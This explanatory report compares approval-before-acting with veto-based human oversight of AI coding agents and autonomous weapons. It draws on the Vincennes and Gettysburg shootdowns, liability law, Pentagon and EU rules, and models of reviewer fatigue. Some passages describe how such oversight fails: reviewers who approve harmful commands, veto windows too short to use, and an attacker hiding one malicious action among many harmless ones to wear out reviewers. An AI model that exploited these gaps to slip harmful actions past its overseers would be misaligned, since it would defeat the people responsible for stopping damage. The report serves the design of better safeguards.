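| Change | Decided as a whole | Recorded | Evidence | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer allows all Python programs | Often not, if the aim was to stop one kind of prompt | In a settings file | Usually the developer's own experience | Yes, by deleting the rule |
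| Auto mode becomes the default, 2026 | Yes, by Anthropic | Publicly | Tests that Anthropic ran or paid for | Yes, by users and administrators |
| Delegation of strikes in Iraq, 2016 | Yes, by senior commanders | Yes, but the details were classified | Officials cited speed | Yes, Townsend could withdraw it |
| President approves named targets, 2022 | Yes, by the president | Yes, with notice to Congress | A review of earlier delegations | Yes, and the 2025 directive eased it |
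| Strike rules eased, 2025 | Yes, by the defence secretary | In an unpublished directive | Officials cited slow responses | Yes, by a new directive |

By this test, the changes to American strike policy were mostly not creep, whatever their consequences for civilians, because senior people chose them. The evidence for them was weak, though. Officials argued that delegation would be faster but published little to show that it would be as safe. The developers' shell rules fit the definition of creep much better. Somebody chose each rule, but probably few users deliberately decided that an agent should be free to run anything. The change of default falls in between, because Anthropic made it openly and with test results, but a user who never looks at the settings hasn't chosen it.

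All five changes are reversible in principle, but not all of them have to be reviewed. Under the 2022 policy, officials normally had to decide each year whether to keep their approval of a named target. A shell rule in Claude Code stays in the settings until someone remembers to delete it.

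## Who answers for the harm?

Suppose the agent deletes the 214 old files, including three that the nightly build needs, and customers receive a broken release the next morning. Under an approval gate, the log shows which developer clicked yes at 2:58 p.m. Under a veto, it shows only that the agent posted a notice at 2:00 p.m. and deleted the files at 3:00 p.m.

The approval gives an investigator someone to question, though it doesn't prove that the developer understood the command. Silence is harder to judge, because the investigator has to find out whose job it was to watch, whether the notice reached them, and whether they had time to understand it and object. The law generally holds people liable for failing to prevent harm only if they had a duty to act. If nobody had the job of watching, the only person left to answer for the harm may be whoever set up the agent.

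### Authority and accountability

Armed forces try to settle in advance who answers for harm. A US Navy captain can delegate authority but remains accountable for how subordinates use it. If a warfare officer fires a missile under command by negation, the captain is accountable whether they approved the shot, stayed silent or were asleep.

*Command responsibility* often means this general rule, but it also has a narrower meaning in the law of war. A commander can be criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes, even without having approved them, if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake about an aircraft's identity is usually not a war crime, so this kind of liability seldom applies to accidental shootdowns.

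A person can also be accountable without being at fault. A captain has to explain whatever the ship does, but whether anyone deserves punishment depends on what they knew and how much time they had. Two American cruisers with the Aegis combat system shot down aircraft by mistake, 36 years apart, and investigators reached very different conclusions about the two captains.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

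On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's crew radioed the commander of the US task force in the Gulf about three minutes before firing. They reported that an Iranian F-14 was approaching, said they intended to shoot it at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away, and asked whether he agreed. He did, but told them to warn the aircraft first.

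The message was partly an "unless otherwise directed" notice and partly a request for permission. The captain, Will Rogers, already had authority to defend his ship. His superior could have said no, but he had no usable live data link and no time to check the ship's report, so he relied on his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis. A second officer therefore shared in the decision without independently checking what the aircraft was.

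The ship sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. Nobody answered, and investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the civilian frequency. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He turned the firing key when it was about ten miles away.

By then his crew had given him a picture that differed sharply from the data in the ship's own computers.

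| What Rogers heard | What the computers recorded |
|---|---|
| The aircraft had sent a military identification code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code of a type that civilian aircraft also use |
| It was descending | It climbed steadily, and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| It had left its route and was moving into an attack position | It stayed inside a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor |

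The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. A sailor had selected the airliner on his screen, but his identification equipment kept monitoring the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Another crew member kept reporting that the airliner was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts thought stress may have led him to interpret the data to fit the attack he expected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that a sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark and the flight was late.

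Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, wrote that Rogers's use of command by negation made him rely even more on his air-defence adviser. The adviser didn't look at the display in front of him before passing on reports that the plane was descending. Another officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

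The investigation found that no one in the US Navy had acted negligently or culpably, and that the task force commander had been right to agree. Crist wrote that the adviser's performance left "room for question". The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, ordered in a memo that an administrative censure be withdrawn, but the person's name is redacted in the version released by the Department of Defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that officials faulted one officer for not verifying what he told the captain. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, argued that Iran was mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

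### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The captain had decided to fire because the ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching.

The Navy released a heavily censored investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft kept failing and that the sailors on watch didn't know. The data link that showed the positions of friendly aircraft had also been dropping out. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

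Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post about the incident, says that one operator had recognised the jet from its radar signals. Apparently he reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system without reaching the captain.

Other people could have stopped the shooting. After the first launch, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg launched both missiles within about a minute, so only a much faster order could have prevented the second shot. But the ship had also targeted a third jet, so the delay could have led to the loss of another aircraft.

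Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation also faulted the admiral commanding the carrier's strike group for not stopping the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain, said that subordinates have some freedom to act but that their superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. On this view, a commander with a veto has a duty to use it and can be at fault for staying silent.

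Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) says investigators found some culpability throughout the chain of command but put most of it on the Gettysburg's captain. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". He gave up command in January 2025, but this may not have been a punishment. According to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), the Navy said he was leaving on schedule.

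The public still doesn't know who received what penalty. A senior Navy official said the service had taken "accountability actions" but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." But Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, publicly accepted blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

### Why did the two captains fare so differently?

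Investigators cleared Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, which killed 290 people, but faulted the captain of the Gettysburg for an incident in which nobody died. The circumstances differed, since Rogers was also fighting gunboats and his equipment was in good order, but the two inquiries also used different standards.

Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time". The Gettysburg investigators judged the ship's captain by the "totality of information available" to him, and held that he could have understood and reduced the risks from his faulty equipment. Rogers would have looked much worse by the investigators' standard, because displays in the same room showed that the airliner was climbing. The Gettysburg's captain thought he was shooting at a missile, so he would have looked better by Crowe's standard.

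The same choice arises with an AI agent. Its log may hold every command, warning and file list that appeared on a developer's screen, and an investigator can easily find the one line that should have alerted the developer. But a developer who had 45 seconds to review the request may never have read that line. An investigator who judges them by the whole log expects them to have read more than anyone could in that time.

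### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation survives, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an ethnography organisation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who remain legally responsible for an aircraft while software controls almost everything it does.

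The Vincennes fits this description only in part. Days before the investigation came out, The Press' *No Navy comment on Vincennes report* (1988) relayed a newspaper story that one officer had drawn most of the blame, and that the report blamed human errors rather than a major malfunction in Aegis. The investigators did find that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design left altitude off the large screens the captain used, and they recommended reconsidering this. In the end, officials excused the crew as well as Aegis. Rogers was also directly involved, since he made the decision to fire.

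The Navy blamed the Gettysburg's captain, but the technology still came under scrutiny. Officials acknowledged that the identification problem also affected other ships, and said they had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

A developer might click yes 300 times in a day, spending five seconds on each request, and approve one harmful action. The reviews would take 25 minutes in total, compared with three hours and 45 minutes at a careful 45 seconds each. In both cases the log would record the developer's name 300 times, and only the timestamps would differ.

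If the harmful request plainly showed that it would erase the live customer database, the developer had the information and the power to refuse, and deserves some of the blame. If it showed only "python3 setup.py", the developer had no practical way to know what the program would do, and blaming them would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

A developer who misses a plain warning in the 287th request is harder to judge. Anthropic's testers made the same mistake, and if most people would, punishing one developer is unlikely to prevent the next mistake. Whoever decided that one person should answer 300 requests a day had more control over the outcome. That may be an employer or the company that designed the prompts, but it may also be the developer, who could have given the agent a copy of the database to work on.

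A person with a veto can be in an even weaker position, like the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not aborting a missile in flight. Criticism is much fairer in the case of the Gettysburg shootdown, when almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire, even after someone had radioed that the target was friendly.

So neither regime protects people from unfair blame. A veto window too short to use and an approval prompt nobody could understand both leave someone to blame without giving them control.

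### Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

An agent can't pay damages or lose its job. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects that courts won't treat agents as legal persons, and says that US law on who is responsible for their actions is unsettled. Responsibility could fall on the user who gave the instruction, the company that deployed the agent or the developer that built it.

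The company that deploys an agent is usually the easiest party for an outsider to hold responsible. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but lost in 2024. Although no employee had approved the promise, the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website.

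Schneier on Security argues that the law should treat AI agents like human agents, who can sign contracts that bind their employers. The Lyon Firm's *Who Is Legally Liable When an AI Agent Makes a Mistake?* describes a similar principle in existing US law. A business that authorises someone to act for it is generally responsible for the consequences of what they do within that authority. This resembles the Navy's rule for captains, because the company can delegate the work but still has to answer to its customers.

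Developers can be liable for a defective product, or for failing to warn users about situations where the agent is likely to make mistakes. According to the website Agent Liability, the European Union's revised product liability rules cover AI systems from 9 December 2026, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the rules protect individuals, and they cover destroyed data only if nobody used it for professional purposes, so they might cover family photos that an agent erased but not a software company's build files.

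Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon's site, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

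According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant was a tool, "however advanced". The requests also came from the user's own browser, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. But those servers did give the assistant instructions for navigating the site, according to the passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

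Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, a user who directed the assistant was the one who gained access, even without approving each click. That could worry people who let agents run unattended, but the ruling concerns one statute and an early stage of the case. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the ruling's limits. The ruling doesn't decide who pays if a shopping agent buys the wrong thing.

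### Does clicking yes shift the blame to the user?

Courts don't yet seem to have decided whether a recorded approval makes the user liable for what the agent does next. The answer will probably depend on who brings the claim.

If a customer sues over the broken release, it should matter little whether the developer approved the deletion, missed a notice or was never asked, because the company shipped the release. Inside the company, the developer's approval could matter a great deal, because a manager looking for someone to discipline will find a name in the log. The company could then pay for the damage while the developer takes the blame for approving a prompt that nobody could have understood.

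If the company tries to recover its losses from the agent's developer, its contract with the developer will matter most. Software contracts commonly limit what the seller owes, but they can't take away the rights of a customer who never signed them. The developer could also argue that the user saw the command and accepted the risk.

But the same record can help the user. A log that includes the prompt may show that the seller asked for approval without saying what the command would do. A seller that has published evidence that most people approve dangerous commands may also struggle to argue that its prompt was an adequate safeguard.

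Changing a setting may be better evidence against a user than approving any single request. Someone who turns on Claude Code's "bypass permissions" mode while the agent has access to a live customer database has made a deliberate choice, against Anthropic's advice and with time to think. That is a better reason to hold them responsible than their approval of the 287th request of the day.

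## What do laws and official policies require?

Official texts may require a person's approval before a system acts, the power for a person to stop it, or only an unspecified amount of human judgment. Whether a missed veto or a careless approval breaks a rule depends on which of these the rule requires. The best-known rule on autonomous weapons, from the US Defense Department, is less strict than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

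### What the Pentagon requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by what they can do once someone has switched them on:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further human input.
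- An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous weapon is approval-gated because the operator must decide which targets to attack, though its software may find and rank possible targets and choose when to fire. An operator-supervised weapon, such as Patriot in its automatic mode, is veto-based. With any other autonomous weapon, people may make no further decisions after switching it on.

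One approval can also cover several shots. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt them down one by one under the original approval.

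Commanders and operators of any of these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive doesn't define that phrase, and the phrase doesn't require a person to approve every shot, because a commander can exercise judgment before any target appears by choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator.

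The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 policy required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft not pick new targets if the link to the operator failed. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. The omission may matter little for weapons that really are semi-autonomous, since by definition they attack only what an operator has selected.

### Approving the weapon instead of the shot

Under the directive's strictest approval rule, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. This is a standing permission for a type of weapon. Unlike a shell rule in Claude Code, it doesn't carry over if the software, mission, surroundings or intended targets change beyond what the officials approved.

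The main exception to this review is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, provided the weapons target equipment rather than people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, whose office handled it, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

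The directive also excludes cyber weapons, unarmed craft and any system that isn't a weapon. It probably wouldn't cover a database like Lavender, which helps officers find targets but doesn't fire on them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the *kill chain*, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

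### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A veto would satisfy that definition, and fixing the damage afterwards might too. The memorandum does not require approval in advance, although commanders remain responsible for meeting their legal obligations.

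The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

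In the same document, Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which included the ban on using AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum doesn't repeat the ban, but the memorandum provides for a classified annex, and other nuclear policies may still require human control.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then deny the US access to their bases. He thought this gave adversaries a motive to cause such incidents by manipulating systems that the Pentagon had fielded too hastily. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations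 as well as by weapons.

Gallego was defending the directive's tests and limits, not a rule that a person must approve each shot. He said the directive ensures that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and "allow for termination".

### The new targeting doctrine and command

The Pentagon also approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites internal documents seen by Bloomberg. The doctrine could give AI a larger role in designating targets.

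*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, claims that commanders will no longer approve each engagement in advance but will supervise AI-generated recommendations, which they may have only seconds to veto. If so, official policy would move from approval to veto for a much wider class of attacks than missile defence.

The blog is weak evidence for such a large claim. The doctrine is unpublished, and a commander who "supervises" recommendations might still have to accept each one before anyone fires. Which regime applies depends on what happens to a recommendation that nobody answers. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September already feared that people wouldn't be able to keep up with the checking.

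Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. A new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act in time. The deadlines she describes concern careers, purchasing and leadership, and don't address which actions the drones may take without asking permission.

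### What the Senate committee proposed

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds checkable requirements. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, stop what it is doing and take manual control. The system must also record how it selected its targets.

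These are mostly the conditions for a usable veto. The draft doesn't require approval of every conventional attack, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft is much stricter on nuclear weapons and would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it wouldn't ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

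The draft would also make the directive's senior review a legal requirement, so the Pentagon couldn't drop it by issuing a new directive. A central record of failures and near misses would help show how often operators step in too late. But the office that checks whether the weapons work faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee draft will bind the Pentagon only if both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it.

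### The European Union's stop button

The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems. Article 14 requires makers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. For example, an employer using AI software to rank job applicants must be able to overrule a ranking, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each one.

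A stricter rule applies to *remote biometric identification*, such as picking a face out of a crowd with cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is an approval gate, since the match can't be used if either person doesn't answer. Separate confirmation is important because the Patriot crews had all relied on the same mistaken track. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration and asylum, the fields where one would most expect such systems.

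None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a coding agent that deletes 214 old files will usually not count as high-risk, so Article 14 won't govern whether it must ask first.

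### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, in a group that works by consensus. The UN's leadership wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. In July, Just Security reported that countries still disagreed even about how to define the weapons.

The draft that negotiators discussed in 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That September, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The group's mandate required it to finish in time for a review conference in November 2026, but even a text adopted there would bind only the countries that later ratified it.

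"Control" sounds stronger than "judgment", the Pentagon's term, but neither word specifies whether a weapon needs a person's approval to fire or may fire unless a person stops it. A government could argue that an operator with a veto has control, or that a commander exercised control by choosing where and for how long the weapon would operate.

### Singapore's advice for civilian agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the official text that comes closest to addressing the developer's problem. It advises organisations to decide in advance at which points an agent must get a person's approval. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment.

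Under this advice, the agent would need approval before erasing the 214 files, but perhaps not before moving them to a trash folder. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends auditing whether human oversight works. It is voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring it.

| Text | Status | Approval before acting | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version is the latest public one | An operator selects the targets of semi-autonomous weapons; senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons | An operator can end an attack by an operator-supervised weapon; AI functions must have an off switch |
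| NSPM-11 | Signed June 2026 | Not required | "Corrective action", which may come afterwards |
| Senate draft | Committee text, June 2026 | Not required for each attack; AI may not decide on a nuclear launch | Required |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Two people for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Required |
| UN draft | No treaty in force | Not agreed | Not agreed |
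| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Advised for high-stakes and irreversible actions | Advised, through monitoring |

### Why drafters leave the wording open

The US government has defended its vague phrase as deliberate. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level of human judgment varies with the situation. A ship facing a dozen missiles at once would be almost defenceless if a person had to approve every shot, but giving a person only a veto would be far too lax for an attack on a city.

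Loose wording also makes agreement easier. According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Countries with very different weapons can accept the word "appropriate" partly because each can decide later what it means.

Critics reply that a rule this flexible hardly restrains anyone. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic argued that the 2023 directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the clinic called for transparent reviews, few waivers and a new treaty.

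The risk is that a veto would count as control even if nobody could use it. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones that all find targets within the same minute, and each drone fires after 30 seconds unless stopped. The design appears to let the operator intervene because the screen has a working stop button, but the operator has only about three seconds per target.

The directive partly addresses this. Its definition requires that the operator be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, which a three-second check might well not allow. For weapons that go through the senior review, officials must also verify that the displays and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. But operator-supervised weapons used for local defence are exempt from the review, although their operators have the least time to decide.

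Outsiders also can't tell how strictly officials apply these tests. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it uses the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

Drafters could keep the flexible standard and still ask for evidence that a veto works. A regulator could require a company or an armed force to plant false targets or harmful requests in realistic exercises, then report how many the operators stopped in time. The acceptable number could differ between a missile defence system and software that ranks job applicants.

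## Which actions should need permission?

A developer can compare the two regimes by the share of harmful actions that people stop. This share is *a* under an approval gate and *n* × *s* under a veto, where *n* is the chance that someone notices the harm and decides to object while the veto window is open, and *s* is the chance that the stop then works. Requiring permission prevents more harm if *a* is larger than *n* × *s*. In the earlier example with five steps that each succeeded 90% of the time, *n* was 0.9³ (73%) and *s* was 0.9² (81%), which gives the same 59%.

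The value of *s* depends mostly on engineering. It is near zero for a chat message to an agent that has stopped following instructions, and near one for a button that shuts down the program.

The value of *n* depends heavily on the length of the window. Suppose a developer looks at the agent's screen every ten minutes and needs 45 seconds to understand a harmful action and object. If the window lasts 3 minutes 45 seconds, *n* is 0.3, because the developer has to look within the first three minutes. If it lasts ten seconds, *n* is zero. A command that erases a database can finish in less than a second, so a veto gives almost no protection against fast, irreversible actions, and even a careless approver gives more.

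### What each arrangement costs

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and two of them are harmful and would cost $10,000 each. The developer's time costs $100 an hour. There are three ways to supervise the agent:

- The developer approves every action. At 45 seconds each, this takes 12.5 hours. The developer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, like Anthropic's testers.
- The developer watches for five hours and can veto anything, with *n* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.9. This catches 27% of harmful actions.
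- The developer approves only the 20 riskiest actions, catching 80% of the harmful ones among them, and watches the rest as before.

| Arrangement | Developer's time | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Approve all 1,000 | $1,250 | $17,280 | $18,530 |
| Veto only | $500 | $14,600 | $15,100 |
| Approve the 20 riskiest, which include both harmful actions | $525 | $4,000 | $4,525 |
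| Approve the 20 riskiest, which include one harmful action | $525 | $9,300 | $9,825 |

The 13.6% comes from an experiment, but the other values, including the 80%, are invented. The totals also leave out the time agents spend waiting for a reviewer.

The ranking changes easily. Requiring approval for every action becomes cheaper than the veto if the developer catches more than about 31% of harmful actions. With a plain prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of them, although half of the requests they saw were harmful. At that rate, requiring approval for every action would cost $12,250. If both harmful actions were too fast to veto, the veto arrangement would cost $20,500, which is worse than no oversight because the developer would have spent five hours watching without preventing any harm.

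Asking permission for just the riskiest actions helps only if people judge those requests more carefully. If the developer still caught 13.6%, the third arrangement would cost $17,805, even if both harmful actions were among the 20. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions that a model had picked out refused 54% of those that went too far. At that rate, the cost would be $9,745. But these people were no stricter than those who reviewed everything.

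The 45-second review time matters much less. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, 1,000 approvals would cost $222 instead of $1,250, a small saving compared with $20,000 of possible harm. Review time matters more when mistakes cost less. If each harmful action cost $100, the developer would spend $1,250 on approvals to prevent at most $200 of harm.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

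The example treats *a* as fixed, but it may fall as the reviewer handles more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this with 125 agent actions. A program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, until it catches only 20% of dangerous actions. Dangerous actions can therefore run without review if the program sends too few, or be approved by an unreliable reviewer if it sends too many.

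| Requests before the reviewer starts to tire | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three versions, sending every action to reviewers is worse than sending only some. But this is a simulation, and the result follows almost directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Nobody fitted the fatigue curve to real people. Assuming that reviewers start out perfect is also very optimistic, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. And because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, the best shares to send for review, 64% and 72%, are no guide to ordinary work, where harm is rare.

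The simulation also suggests that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the program sends 88% of harmless actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions is enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100.

On these deliberately hard cases, however, the program that picks which actions to send could catch every dangerous one only by also sending nearly every safe one. It was also often debatable which actions were safe. When a language model labelled the actions in the role of three different reviewers, it called 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one. Choosing the 20 riskiest actions out of 1,000 may therefore be the hardest part of the third arrangement.

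### Choosing the actions to gate

Developers can often tell before an agent starts whether an action can be undone, because that depends mainly on the agent's tools. This makes reversibility a more practical test than a general risk score. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they change anything outside the agent and whether another action would exactly reverse them.

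Irreversible actions seem to be rare enough for people to review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a Claude model judged each action separately and from limited information, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps.

Designers can also make more actions reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state of a system before any destructive action, so that someone can restore it. Restoring the system can't undo an email or a payment, because the effects are outside it, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for these irreversible actions. Few researchers have worked on undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing outside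 effects were even rarer.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outside messages don't all need the same oversight, but that a designer should explicitly choose an arrangement for each. For a coding agent, the choices might look like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Search files or run tests | There is little to undo | Standing permission |
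| Edit files under version control | The developer restores the old version | Standing permission, with a review soon afterwards |
| Move the 214 old files to a trash folder | The developer restores them, if the build hasn't failed yet | Veto, with a window that closes before the nightly build |
| Lock an account that a thief may be using | The owner is locked out for a while | Act at once and tell the owner |
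| Erase a database, pay a new supplier or publish a report | Nobody can reliably undo it | Approval, with a prompt that shows the effects |
| Widen the agent's own permissions | Later mistakes happen without a prompt | Approval |

An action doesn't need permission just because it's irreversible. A meeting reminder can't be unsent, but a wrong one does little harm, and asking about every reminder would use up attention the developer needs for reviewing payments. Some irreversible actions, as in missile defence, also have to go ahead without permission because waiting would be worse.

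Products already mix arrangements within one agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refuses some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" requires a person to supervise actively. This is meant to raise *n* by making sure that someone is looking.

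### Approving a plan

Runtime approval is common despite its problems. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in real-world use and found it in 15 of them as of April 2026. They concluded that no existing type of safeguard combines strong protection with little effort for the user. Designers have therefore looked for ways to make agents ask less often.

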